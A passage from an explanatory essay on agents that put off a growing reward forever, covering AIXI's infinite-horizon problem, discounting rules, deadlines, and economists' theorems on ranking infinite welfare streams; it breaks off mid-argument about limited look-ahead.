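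If the agent could reconsider at step 1,000, it would wait, so the commitment has to remove that option. Forming a plan isn't enough. Eve might plan to take only the first million pieces, but after the millionth she has as good a reason to take the next one as she had to take any of the others.

A plan can be enough to stop an agent from putting off its goal forever if the agent is merely indifferent each time it chooses. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he happens to say "0" forever. They think Fred was irrational not to form an intention at the start to say "1", if he could have formed one and it would have made him more likely to say it. He would have had no reason to abandon that intention later,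 whereas the agent with the growing prize does have a reason, because waiting makes the prize larger.

Real foundations can use either kind of arrangement. NCFP's *Alternatives to Perpetuity* (2005), a guide for family foundations, defines a "sunset" as a closing date, usually stated in a foundation's trust document or bylaws. A "spend down" is a policy of regularly or periodically paying out more than the 5 per cent minimum, which may shorten the foundation's life but sets no closing date. The founder of the Beldon Fund, an environmental foundation with about $100 million at its peak, decided in 1998 that it should spend everything by 2008. A donor can therefore settle on a date, but cannot choose it by looking for the one that maximises the total good the trust will do.

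Some cases need a more reliable commitment than others. Eve has to turn down infinitely many pieces. If she has a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in each time, and these chances are independent, she is certain to give in infinitely often and lose her place in the Garden. The button agent has to act only once, so if its commitment has a 1 per cent chance of failing at step 1,000, it still collects its prize 99 times out of 100.

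### Stopping at random

An agent can also leave the time to chance. With the uncapped button, suppose it flips a fair coin each time the prize reaches a power of two, so at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. It presses on heads and keeps waiting on tails. It has a 1/2 chance of collecting 2 units, a 1/4 chance of collecting 4, a 1/8 chance of collecting 8, and so on. The expected payoff is

2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

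which grows without limit. The agent is also certain to press eventually, since the chance of an endless run of tails is zero. It therefore has an infinite expected payoff without waiting forever. The same sum appears in the St. Petersburg game, an old puzzle about a gamble with an infinite expected payoff.

The infinite figure overstates how well the agent usually does. Half the time it collects only 2 units. It collects more than 1,000 units only if the first nine flips all come up tails, which has a chance of 1 in 512, so an agent that pressed at step 1,000 would do better 511 times out of 512.

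The random rule isn't the best policy either. The agent would get exactly one unit more every time if it pressed one step after the coin came up heads. The expected values don't reflect this improvement, because both rules have an infinite expected payoff. Randomness helps even less with the capped button. Pressing with probability 1/2 at every step gives an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 3/4 for pressing at step 2. For any random rule, pressing at some fixed step gives more than the rule's expected payoff, because that expected payoff is below 1 and the payoffs for fixed steps get arbitrarily close to 1.

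In the triple-or-nothing game, random quitting reduces the chance of ruin. Suppose the agent quits with probability 1/3 before each flip. Its expected payoff is infinite, because quitting after each possible number of heads (0, 1, 2 and so on) contributes 1/3 to the total. It also has a one in two chance of leaving with something, compared with one in 1,024 if it plans to flip ten times.

A random rule does specify when to act, because the coin picks the step, but an agent that can reconsider has no reason to follow it. Suppose the coin comes up heads at step 2, where pressing pays 2 units. If the agent ignores this result and resumes flipping at step 4, its expected payoff is 4 × 1/2 + 8 × 1/4 + ..., which is infinite. The same comparison favours ignoring the coin whenever it comes up heads, so the agent never presses. Casper describes a related failure in an agent that has just finished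 a St. Petersburg game. If offered another game in exchange for all its winnings and a fee, the agent accepts, because its winnings are finite and it values the new game at infinity. It would accept the same offer after every game, and lose money each time.

An agent that stops at random must therefore also be bound to the result, for example by wiring the coin to the button. An unintended source of chance would also work. Suppose an agent means to wait at every step but has a one-in-ten-million chance of pressing the uncapped button by accident. It is certain to press eventually, and collects 10 million units on average. At every step it correctly judges that waiting is worth more than pressing now, because it can count on a later accident. The kind of slip that is certain to get Eve expelled from the Garden gives this agent a consistent policy, which the agent with perfect self-control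 and accurate foresight could not have.

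## A universal learning agent with no end to its life

The growing prize also causes trouble for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, if its life has no end. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed AIXI and gave an early version of its formula in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000).

At each step, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to get as much total reward as possible. If it knew the environment, it could in principle find the best action by working through every possible future, from the last step back to the first.

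AIXI doesn't know the environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. An n-bit program gets weight 2^(−n), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. AIXI drops any program that fails to reproduce what it has observed so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining weights. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward under these weights, though AIXI doesn't get the highest possible reward in every environment.

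No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute all these weights. The model is still useful here because its agent has unlimited computing power and learns from everything it observes, so if the agent still puts off its reward forever, slow or careless reasoning can't be the cause.

The formula needs a last step, m, from which to plan backwards. Without one, the total rewards may be infinite. An agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step and an agent that gets 1 at every second step both have infinite totals, although the first clearly does better. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) calls the choice of horizon "the only significant arbitrariness" in the model.

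### Ten days of work for a hundred days of holiday

Hutter tests the infinite horizon on an agent that can earn holidays. Each day it either works for no reward or tries to take a day off. After s consecutive days of work, it can take up to s² days of holiday, each with a reward of 1.

If the agent lives for m days, its best plan is to work for a single stretch of s days and spend the rest of its life on holiday. It should work just long enough to earn the remaining s² days of holiday, so s + s² = m.

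| Length of life | Days of work | Days of holiday |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the agent lives for 110 days, an eleventh day of work would only replace a day of holiday. If it stopped after nine days, it would earn 81 days off and could fill the remaining 20 days with 4 more days of work and 16 of holiday, for a total of 97 days off. Alternating between 2 days of work and 4 days of holiday would give only about 73 days off.

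In Hutter's example, headed "Immortal agents are lazy", a longer life is better for the agent because it spends a smaller share of it working, but its first day of holiday also comes later. Hutter defines the immortal agent's action on each day as one that remains best for arbitrarily long lives. A best plan has the agent still working on day 50 if its life lasts at least 2,550 days, and on day 1,000 if its life lasts at least 1,001,000 days. The same is true of every other day if the life is long enough, so the immortal agent works every day and never collects any reward.

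This is the same pattern as with the capped button, except that here the reward per day approaches 1 as life gets longer.

Hutter first describes the failure for an agent that knows the rule about holidays from the start. He says AIXI "probably" fails too, because he expects it to discover the rule after trying both actions for a while and then behave the same way.

A very long finite life isn't much safer. Hutter mentions 2 to the power of 65,536 as a horizon that is large but simple to describe. An agent with that horizon would plan to work for a number of days nearly 10,000 digits long before starting its holiday. If its machine wore out after a century, the agent would never have taken the holiday.

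### Why long-run averages do not help

Since many policies earn an infinite total, we might compare their average reward per day instead. Alternating 2 days of work with 4 of holiday gives an average of 2/3, and alternating 10 with 100 gives 10/11. There is even a best policy, which is to work 1 day and rest 1, then work 2 and rest 4, then work 3 and rest 9, and so on. Its average is 0.875 after ten rounds and about 0.985 after a hundred, and it approaches 1 in the long run.

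But the long-run average doesn't depend on what happens in any finite stretch of time. The agent could work for a million days before starting on its rounds, and its average would still approach 1. Hutter notes more generally that if an agent follows any policy for the first k steps and the best policy afterwards, those first steps often don't affect its average.

By this measure, an agent that chooses day by day therefore loses nothing if it works today and starts its rounds tomorrow. The same will be true tomorrow. Judged by its average, the agent with a growing prize is something like the original button agent, which doesn't mind waiting. If it always waits, its average is 0, although no single day's choice lowered it. It could avoid this by making a plan at the start, as Fred could with his endless choices between "0" and "1".

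Some streams of reward have no long-run average. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives the example of a reward of 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four steps, 0 for eight, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Hutter also considered ranking policies by the difference between their total rewards, but this difference may never converge either.

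### When a best policy exists

The most recent theorem on the subject concerns a version of AIXI that can have goals other than reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let the agent assign a utility to each complete history of its actions and observations. They warn that some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. In their example, which closely resembles the capped button, an agent that doesn't discount gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action.

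They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history determines the utility of the whole history as closely as we like. Their example violates this condition. An agent that has waited for a million steps may wait forever and get 0, or act at the next step and get nearly 1, and waiting longer doesn't bring these two results closer together.

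The proof also relies on the agent having only finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. Any infinite sequence of policies then contains a subsequence that settles, step by step, on a single policy. If the policies in the subsequence keep improving, continuity ensures that the value of the policy they settle on equals the limit of their values. Continuity fails in the example, where policies such as "act at step 10", "act at step 100" and "act at step 1,000" settle on "never act", which is worth 0 even though their values approach 1.

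Discounted reward satisfies the condition if the weights on all future steps add up to a finite number, because the steps after a late enough point then have little total weight. Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that a best policy exists in that case. Wyeth and Hutter extend this result to goals that aren't sums of rewards. They also note that a policy that is best at the start remains best later, except in situations that have no chance of arising. An agent that follows such a policy has no reason to keep putting off its plans.

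Continuity is a strong requirement, though. "Press the button at some time" isn't a continuous goal if the agent doesn't care when, since after any length of waiting the agent may still either succeed or fail. "Never destroy the world" isn't continuous either, because a world that has survived for a million steps may still end at the next one. Both goals can have best policies (for the first, pressing the button at once), but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

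AIXI might not need a discount rule, because it never completely rules out that its life will end. Some of the programs it considers eventually stop producing observations. Some researchers interpret this as a chance of death, which acts like a discount. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses at every step between a safe reward of 1 and a risky reward of 2. Each time it takes the risk, there is a one-half chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. If the steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe reward is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3.

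But AIXI's expectation of death isn't a reliable substitute for discounting. Hutter proved that the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities as it gains experience. So if its environment never ends, the probability it assigns to an end at the next step shrinks towards zero. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong arguments that the programs that stop give the agent any information about its real chance of death.

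### Hutter's ways of weighting the future

Hutter considered several rules for weighting the future, looking for one that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice. He compared them by their effective horizon, which he defined in 2006 as the number of steps it takes for the remaining weight to fall to half or less. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a more general definition, with any small fraction in place of half.

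| Rule | Weight on step k | Effective horizon at age k |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | half the remaining life |
| Exponential | γ^k | constant, about 14 steps if γ = 0.95 |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√k)/√k | grows like the square root of k |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | k |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | roughly k² |
| Universal | 2^(−K(k)) | grows faster than any computable function |

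A fixed lifetime is the right choice if the agent's designers know how long they will run it. Usually they don't, and Hutter points out that they may decide how long to run it based on how well it does.

Exponential discounting gets the holiday agent to stop working. With γ = 0.95, and if it takes each holiday in full, its best plan is to work for 5 days, rest for 25 and repeat. The designer still has to choose γ, which in effect sets a time scale. The best stretch of work is 11 days with γ = 0.99 and about 35 with γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the first holiday is delayed without limit, and the original problem returns.

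Whatever γ the designer chooses, some tasks will require looking further ahead. Hutter remarks that looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Looking only a short way ahead also hinders learning. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between slot machines whose average payouts it doesn't know. Testing a machine may reduce the agent's winnings now and increase them only later. So for any fixed γ below 1, even an agent that plans perfectly can settle on a worse machine and never discover that another is better.

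Power discounting avoids a fixed time scale by letting the effective horizon grow with the agent's age. The weight on step k is k^(−α), with α above 1. The effective horizon is about equal to the agent's age if α is 2, about three times the age if α is 1.5, and about a thousand times the age if α is 1.1. Hutter finds α = 2 appealing because people of age k seldom seem to plan for more than about the next k years.

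Power discounting looks like the hyperbolic discounting that makes people change their plans, since both use weights that fall roughly like 1/k or 1/k². But a hyperbolic discounter counts days from the present, so the weight on a particular day changes as that day approaches. Power discounting counts from the start of the agent's life, so each day's weight stays fixed. The agent becomes more patient as it gets older, but its original plan already accounts for this.

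Under this rule with quadratic weights, the best length for a stretch of work grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the holiday agent's age, from about 85 days at age 10,000 to about 850 days at age 1,000,000. The agent's average reward therefore approaches 1. The exponential agent with γ = 0.95 keeps working 5 days in every 30, and its average never exceeds about 5/6.

This fits the main theorem of Hutter's 2006 paper, which compares two measures of the same stream of rewards. One is the long-run average. The other is the discounted value of the rewards still to come, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. If both approach a limit over time, and the discount weights never increase from one step to the next, the two limits are equal. For the quadratic agent, both approach 1. For the exponential agent, the average approaches 5/6, but the discounted value has no limit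 because it keeps swinging between about 0.71 at the start of a stretch of work and about 0.92 at the start of a holiday. Since the theorem only compares two ways of scoring the same rewards, it doesn't mean that an agent can safely maximise the average directly.

Universal discounting, which Hutter favoured in 2003, gives more weight to steps whose numbers are easy to describe. The difficulty of describing a number k is measured by K(k), the length of the shortest program that prints it. The weights add up to a finite number, but they fall so slowly that the agent is extremely far-sighted. A designer who wanted a less patient agent could scale down the later rewards.

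Under this rule, the weights don't fall steadily, because 1,000,000 is easier to describe than most of the numbers just below it. An agent that could press a button once, for the same prize at any time, might therefore wait a few steps for a round number. It would still press, since some remaining step always has the greatest weight. No program can compute K exactly, which is a bigger drawback. Leike's thesis assumes a computable discount function, which rules out this one.

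By 2006 Hutter was recommending quadratic discounting instead. In 2003 he had left open whether the horizon matters much, as long as it is large and simple. He conjectured, without proof, that AIXI would behave correctly with an infinite horizon in environments less extreme than the one with the holidays, where a reward can depend on work done arbitrarily long ago.

### Three discount rules in a simulation

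The simulation by Lamont and colleagues, in which an agent chose between 4 now and 1,000 after six steps, was an early attempt to test these rules in a running program. It used AIXIjs, a web-based platform for simulating such agents. The agent was a version of AIXI that already knew its environment, so learning couldn't explain any differences in its behaviour.

| Discount rule | Setting | What the agent did | Total reward in 200 steps |
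|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | took the 4 every time | 792 |
| Exponential | γ from 0.6 to 1 | collected the 1,000 every six steps | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1.0 to 1.6 | took the 4 every time | 792 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | took the 4, always planning to start at the next step | 792 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 2.0 to 3.0 | collected the 1,000 every six steps | 33,000 |
| Power | α = 1.01 | took the 4 for about 100 steps, then gradually switched | 15,412 |

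With γ = 0.5, the exponential agent moved erratically between the two rewards. With γ = 1, it didn't discount and still did well, but we can infer little about immortal agents from this because it only looked ten steps ahead. The power discounter began to collect the 1,000 after about 100 steps, later went back to the 4 for a few steps, and had stopped collecting the 4 by the end. Lamont and colleagues take this to show that its effective horizon grows with age. They found changes of plan only in the hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8.

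That last result agrees with the theory, but the rest of the table is harder to explain. A larger κ should make an agent less patient, but in the simulation the agents with a larger κ were more patient. By the paper's formula, starting on the 1,000 immediately was the best plan for every κ in the table.

The formula doesn't explain the power discounter's first hundred steps either. At step 1, it valued the 1,000 it could collect at step 6 at about 164 and six rewards of 4 at about 10, so it should have started working toward the 1,000 at once. Even the exponential agent with γ = 0.4 should have preferred the 1,000, which it valued at about 10.2, to six rewards of 4, which it valued at about 6.6.

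The approximate search is one possible cause. The agent estimated the value of its plans by sampling possible futures, and Lamont and colleagues needed ten times as many samples with power discounting to prevent erratic behaviour. They also say the results depend on choosing suitable settings for the search. An error in the program could also be the cause.

Hyperbolic discounting can still produce endless delay in this environment, but it has to be much steeper. Suppose κ is 10 and the agent looks ten steps ahead, so it sees only one reward of 1,000. Starting at once is worth about 1,000/51, or 19.6. Taking one 4 first and then starting is worth about 4 + 1,000/61, or 20.4. Taking two 4s first is worth only about 18.4, because the second 4 counts for very little. The agent's best plan is therefore to take the 4 now and start at the next step. At the next step the weights are the same, so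 the agent makes the same plan again and never starts.

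## Discounting, deadlines and limited look-ahead as remedies

Any discounting, even slight, gives the original button agent a reason to press immediately. With γ = 0.9, pressing now is worth 1 and pressing at the next step is worth 0.9, so the agent loses value by waiting even if it is certain that its successor will press. With γ = 0.999999 it loses much less, but an agent that compares the two values exactly still presses now.

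Discounting also rules out the circular values that made waiting look harmless. For an agent that always waits, Fallenstein and Soares's equations give EU(0) = EU(0), which any number satisfies. With the discount, the equation becomes EU(0) = 0.9 × EU(0), which only 0 satisfies. This doesn't help an agent whose theory proves its own soundness, because that theory is inconsistent and proves every statement with or without the discount.

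If the prize grows, the result depends on how fast. The table shows the value of a press at various steps, discounted to step 1 with γ = 0.9.

| Prize at step t | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 9 | Step 10 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.135 |
| 1 − (1/2)^t | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.709 | 0.636 | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.135 |
| t | 1 | 1.8 | 2.43 | 3.28 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 2.70 |
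| 2^t | 2 | 3.6 | 6.48 | 21.0 | 220 | 397 | about 141,600 |

The agent takes the capped prize at step 3. It takes the prize of t at step 9 or 10, which are exactly tied because waiting from step 9 to step 10 multiplies the prize by 10/9 and the discount weight by 9/10. The tie doesn't lead to endless delay. If the agent waits at step 9, it presses at step 10, because 10 units now are worth more than 11 units one step later, which are discounted to 11 × 0.9 = 9.9. Exponential discounting is time-consistent, so the agent doesn't change its plan as the steps pass.

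The agent never takes the doubling prize, because each step of waiting multiplies the prize's discounted value by 1.8. Casper warns that discounting fails in this way whenever the prize grows faster than the discount shrinks it. The agent would need a γ below 1/2 to press at once. If γ were exactly 1/2, a press would be worth 2 at every step, so the agent would be indifferent about when to press, as it was with the original button.

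A best step exists if the discounted prize shrinks towards zero as the agent waits, because only finitely many steps can then beat any given positive value. Exponential discounting ensures this for every capped prize and for prizes that grow like t or t². Slower discounting does so for fewer prizes. Under the quadratic weights that Hutter recommended, 1/(t(t + 1)), a prize of t is worth 1/(t + 1), so the agent presses at once. But a prize of t² is worth t/(t + 1), which rises through 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 towards 1, so no step is best. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 takes the t² prize at step 19.

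A more patient agent waits longer. With γ = 0.99, it takes the prize of t at step 99 or 100 and the capped prize at step 6. With γ = 0.999, it takes the prize of t at step 999 or 1,000 and the capped prize at step 9. A designer who raises γ so that the agent will take on long projects therefore also makes it press the button later.

Discounting also works only if the agent responds to small losses. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.999 and the agent accepts any plan whose value is within 1 per cent of the best available. Pressing at the next step instead of now lowers the plan's value by only 0.1 per cent, so the delay is acceptable. If the agent reconsiders its options at every step, it can keep accepting the same delay and never press.

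### A risk of failure in place of impatience

An agent that doesn't care when things happen may still face a risk that works like a discount. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance between each step and the next that the line of successors ends, say because somebody scraps the machine. A press planned for step t then happens with probability 0.9^(t−1). These probabilities equal the discount weights for γ = 0.9, so the table also gives this agent's expected prizes, and it makes the same choices as the discounting agent. An agent with both the discount and the risk multiplies the two factors, so its prize loses 19 per cent of its weight at each step instead of 10. If the prize is t, this agent presses at step 5.

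The two agents make the same choices but get different results. When the agent at risk aims for step 10, it gets there only 39 per cent of the time and otherwise collects nothing. With the doubling prize, it always waits, so the machine is certain to break down before the agent collects anything.

Without a discount, the risk that a successor will fail to press the button gives the first agent a reason to press it now only if the failure is permanent. If each successor has a 10 per cent chance of missing its turn, but the next one can still press, one of them will eventually do so as long as they keep trying. The first agent therefore loses nothing by leaving the button to them.

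If the prize has no cap, the risk also has to last for the agent to stop putting off the press. Suppose the chance of a breakdown is 1/4 after the first step, 1/9 after the second, 1/16 after the third, and so on. The chance of reaching step t is then (t + 1)/(2t), which never falls below one half. The agent still presses the original button at once and takes the capped prize at step 4. But when the prize is t, a plan to press at step t is worth (t + 1)/2, which keeps growing with t, so the agent never presses. An agent that learns from experience can end up facing a shrinking risk like this by its own estimate, because the longer it survives, the safer it may think it is.

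### How discounting helps an agent trust proofs

In Fallenstein's chain of sound theories, an agent can trust its successor's proofs about "never" goals but not about "sometime" goals. Fallenstein and Soares found that discounting extends this trust to ordinary goals, because it turns the comparison between two plans into a "never" claim.

They let each future step yield a utility between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to a finite total. The suggester must now prove that the discounted sum for its proposed action is at least as large as the sum for the fallback. Write A(T) for the part of the action's sum that comes from steps up to T, R(T) for the total weight of all the steps after T, and F(T′) for the fallback's sum up to step T′. The comparison is then equivalent to this:

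For all T and T′, A(T) + R(T) ≥ F(T′).

The left side is the most the action could be worth given its results up to step T, because no later step can yield more than 1. The right side is the least the fallback could be worth. If the action is worse than the fallback, then the left side is below the right side for a large enough T, and a finite calculation can show this. The action is therefore at least as good as the fallback exactly when no such calculation succeeds.

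In the button example, this can take only a few steps. With γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. The fallback, pressing now, is worth 1. Suppose a successor's theory proved that waiting is at least as good, although nobody will ever press. After 22 steps without a press, the remaining weight is 10 × 0.9^22, or about 0.985, which is less than 1, so the claim is false. If somebody presses one step late, the estimate for waiting falls below 1 after 44 steps, when it is 0.9 plus a remaining weight of 0.097, or 0.997.

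A consistent theory that can do this arithmetic cannot prove the false claim. Without the discount, no finite calculation could refute it.

This works only if the utilities, the weights and their total are all fractions that a program can compute. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that an agent using one theory in the chain can show that any comparison a later version proves in the next theory is true. They say this leads to a result similar to their earlier one about approving rewrites, but they don't work out every detail.

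The method depends on the words "at least as good", which caused the trouble in the original button argument. An action is strictly better than the fallback if its lowest estimate will at some point exceed the fallback's highest. A consistent theory can be wrong about such a "sometime" claim, so the strict rule in Schmidhuber's machine would need stronger trust between successors.

Discounting can justify a small loss now for a large gain at the next step, which model polymorphism in its simple form couldn't. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the next step is worth 0.9 now, so it is worth giving up 0.5 now to get it.

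### Requiring late acts to matter little

Fallenstein suggested a more general remedy for Taylor's line of agents with a shared oracle, which was to require that the agents' utility be a continuous function of their actions. Sufficiently late actions could then change the utility only slightly. The hope was to prove that such agents act optimally.

A discount solves Taylor's version of the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth at most 0.9, whatever the oracle answers, while pressing is still worth 1. This removes the tie that allowed every agent to wait, so every agent must press.

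Neither the capped prize nor the original goal meets this condition, which Wyeth and Hutter's theorem also requires. The remedy therefore works by replacing such a goal with one in which a very late success is hardly better than failure.

That is easy to accept for a button, but harder for the lasting civilisation discussed with Taylor's result. A continuous utility function implies that, for some t, a civilisation that dies after t steps is almost as good as one that lasts forever. If each step of civilisation is equally good and γ is 0.9, the first 44 steps contain 99 per cent of the total value. With γ = 0.999 per year, the first 4,603 years do. No γ below 1 can express the view of someone who rejects this implication for every t.

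### Continuity against equal treatment

Economists faced this conflict long before the button example, when they asked how to rank infinite streams of welfare levels, one for each generation. *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) showed that simple assumptions about such a ranking, including continuity but not a preference for earlier benefits, imply impatience for broad classes of streams.

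Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out a later theorem of his that leads all the way to exponential discounting. Its five assumptions are:

- Continuity: a small change in a stream doesn't drastically change its place in the ranking.
- Sensitivity: the first generation's welfare sometimes matters.
- Independence: how we trade off some generations against each other doesn't depend on how well off the rest are.
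- Stationarity: if two streams begin with the same value, removing it and moving everything else one step earlier doesn't change which stream is better.
- Monotonicity: a stream in which every generation does at least as well is at least as good.

Any complete ranking of bounded streams that meets all five assumptions must order them by a weighted sum of the generations' utilities, with weights that shrink by a constant factor between 0 and 1 from each generation to the next. The theorem doesn't determine the factor. Lauwers reports that Koopmans included the independence assumption for convenience and didn't think it realistic.

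Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied what such assumptions imply about impatience. His best-known result is that no complete, continuous ranking of streams can both treat generations equally, so that swapping the welfare of any two leaves a stream equally good, and rank a stream higher whenever at least one generation gains and none loses.

The button example gives a short proof for the kind of continuity Fallenstein had in mind. Pressing the button gives a benefit of 1 at the step where it happens, and every other step gives 0. By equal treatment, pressing at any step is as good as pressing at step 1. The later the press, the longer the stream of benefits matches that of never pressing, so by continuity never pressing must be at least as good as pressing at step 1. Contradicting this, pressing at step 1 must be better than never pressing, because it makes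 one step better and none worse.

The impossibility remains if the distance between two streams is instead the largest difference at any single step, a measure Diamond also used. The short proof fails under this measure, because a press at step 1,000,000 is no closer to "never press" than a press at step 1 is.

Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2006), in *On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation of Infinite Utility*, prove a related result for this second kind of closeness. They replace equal treatment with a mild preference for equality, by which sharing a fixed total evenly among the first n generations never makes a stream worse. Their argument works on any stream of positive values that fade towards 0, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on:

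1. Every generation is better off than in a stream of zeros, so the fading stream is better than the zeros.
2. Share the first n values evenly. Each of those generations then gets about 0.29 if n is 10, 0.05 if n is 100, and 0.007 if n is 1,000.
3. As n grows, the shared stream comes as close as we like to the stream of zeros at every step.
4. By continuity, the fading stream must therefore be better than the shared stream once n is large enough.
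5. But the preference for equality says that it isn't.

Hara and colleagues need only half of the usual continuity assumption, and they allow the ranking to be incomplete and even to contain cycles. The conflict is therefore hard to blame on too strict a definition of a ranking.

Continuity is easier to question. Lauwers calls it a rather technical condition that depends on the chosen measure of distance, and under one such measure every ranking is continuous. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that if continuity is not required, there is a complete ranking that treats all times equally and counts every improvement. But Lauwers and William Zame later showed that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, so an agent couldn't use it to make choices.

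The remaining option is an ordering that leaves some pairs of streams unranked. The overtaking criterion, for example, prefers one stream to another if its running total is ahead from some step onwards. In the original button problem, it sensibly treats presses at steps 5 and 9 as equally good and ranks never pressing below both. It also prefers the lasting civilisation to one that dies at any step t. But it gives the agent no reason to press today rather than later, and with a growing prize it ranks every later press above every earlier one.

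### What a discount gives up

In growth economics, the discount rate determines whether a best plan exists. Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, considered a society that divides its output between consumption and investment forever. If each period is valued by its average welfare, a best plan exists when the discount rate is zero but not when it is negative, because the society can then always do better by putting off the reward for its earlier saving a little longer.

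A zero discount rate on average welfare gives less weight to each person in a larger generation. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, counting everyone equally means giving each year's average welfare 1 per cent more weight than the year before's. This is a negative discount rate, so no best plan exists. Koopmans concluded that there seems to be no way to give equal weight to everyone who will ever live if the population grows indefinitely. He thought the open-endedness of the future puts "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

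Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains the failure with what Koopmans called the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. A society can save now and later spend its capital on a burst of consumption. As with the growing prize, waiting increases the payoff, here because the population grows and a later splurge benefits more people. So the society keeps saving and the splurge never comes.

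Shiell's own remedy rules out any plan under which consumption ever falls. This excludes splurges, because they use up capital and people would have to consume less afterwards. People then have no reason to save up for a splurge, and a best plan exists that counts everyone equally. Under that plan, consumption rises to the highest level the economy can sustain and stays there. The remedy avoids discounting, but a society that adopts it has to turn down some gains in total welfare because they wouldn't last.

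In his 1975 Nobel lecture, which Lauwers quotes, Koopmans defended positive discounting on the grounds that it merely denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption that would require a great sacrifice from the present. He called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." That is a fair defence if later generations will be richer anyway. Lauwers points out that it is much weaker if growth can reverse, and gives an example involving a forest.

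In the example, people can cut the forest at a sustainable rate, which gives every generation a utility of 0.25 forever. Alternatively, n generations can accept a utility of 0.1 each while the forest expands, and the next n can cut it at full capacity and get 1 each. The forest then dies out, and every later generation gets 0. With γ = 0.9, the best choice is n = 8, which leaves nothing from the seventeenth generation on. Scaled so that a constant utility keeps its own value, this plan is worth about 0.302, compared with 0.25 for sustainable cutting. Greater patience delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. With γ = 0.99, the best n is 79, and the forest disappears after 158 generations.

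Small differences in the discount rate also have large effects. Lauwers compares rates of 1.4 and 2.7 per cent a year. To be worthwhile, a dollar invested today must return about $16 in 200 years at the lower rate and about $206 at the higher. A designer who adds a discount only to get a button pressed also determines how the agent weighs everything else in the distant future.

### Deadlines

A deadline removes the agent's late options without changing its attitude to time. We can work out what the agent will do by reasoning backwards from the last step, provided that each agent in the sequence correctly predicts what the later ones will do.

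With the original button and a deadline at step 100, the last agent has to press. Every earlier agent gets 1 whether it presses or waits, so the deadline gives none of them a reason to press.

With a prize of t, the agent at step 100 again presses, since it gets 100 instead of 0. The agent at step 99 can take 99 or leave 100 to its successor, so it waits. The agent at step 98 knows that waiting leads to a press at step 100, so it waits too, as does every earlier agent. The capped prize gives the same result. In both cases the prize grows until the last step, so waiting until then is now the best policy.

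There is no best deadline, though, just as there is no best date for an agent that binds itself, because a later one always yields more. Shiell shows the same thing in the growth model. With a fixed end date, the society has exactly one best plan, under which consumption rises throughout and the capital runs out on the last day. As the end date moves further off, the society saves more under its best plan, and in the limit it saves everything.

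A discount can determine which deadline to choose, but it may also make the deadline unnecessary. With γ = 0.9 and a prize of t units for pressing at step t, a deadline at step 100 changes nothing, because the agent presses at step 9 or 10 anyway. A deadline at step 5 makes it settle for 5 units. With the doubling prize, the discount alone doesn't get the agent to press, so it presses at step 100 only because of the deadline.

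An uncertain deadline makes the agent act before the last possible moment. Suppose the machine will shut down after some step from 1 to 100, with each step equally likely. The chance that the agent can still press at step t is (101 − t)/100, so it presses the original button at once. If pressing at step t instead pays t, the expected payoff is t(101 − t)/100, which is highest at steps 50 and 51, where it is 25.5. If the machine is still running at step 50, the agent has no reason to change this plan. Pressing then pays 50, and waiting one more step has the same expected payoff, because the chance of getting 51 is 50/51.

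### A window that moves with the agent

Limited look-ahead is like a deadline measured from the agent's current step. Casper claims that an agent is safe from endless delay if it cares only about the next n steps. If its policy doesn't press the button within those steps, the agent gets no value from the button and would do better to change the policy. He accepts that any choice of n is arbitrary, since a larger n would always allow a larger prize.

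Whether he is right depends on how the agent works out the value of waiting. Take the prize of t and an agent that counts three steps, the present one and the next two. Suppose it correctly predicts what it will do. One consistent policy is to press at step 3 or, if it somehow misses that, at step 6, then step 9, and so on:

- At step 1, the agent foresees a press at step 3. That pays 3 instead of 1, so it waits.
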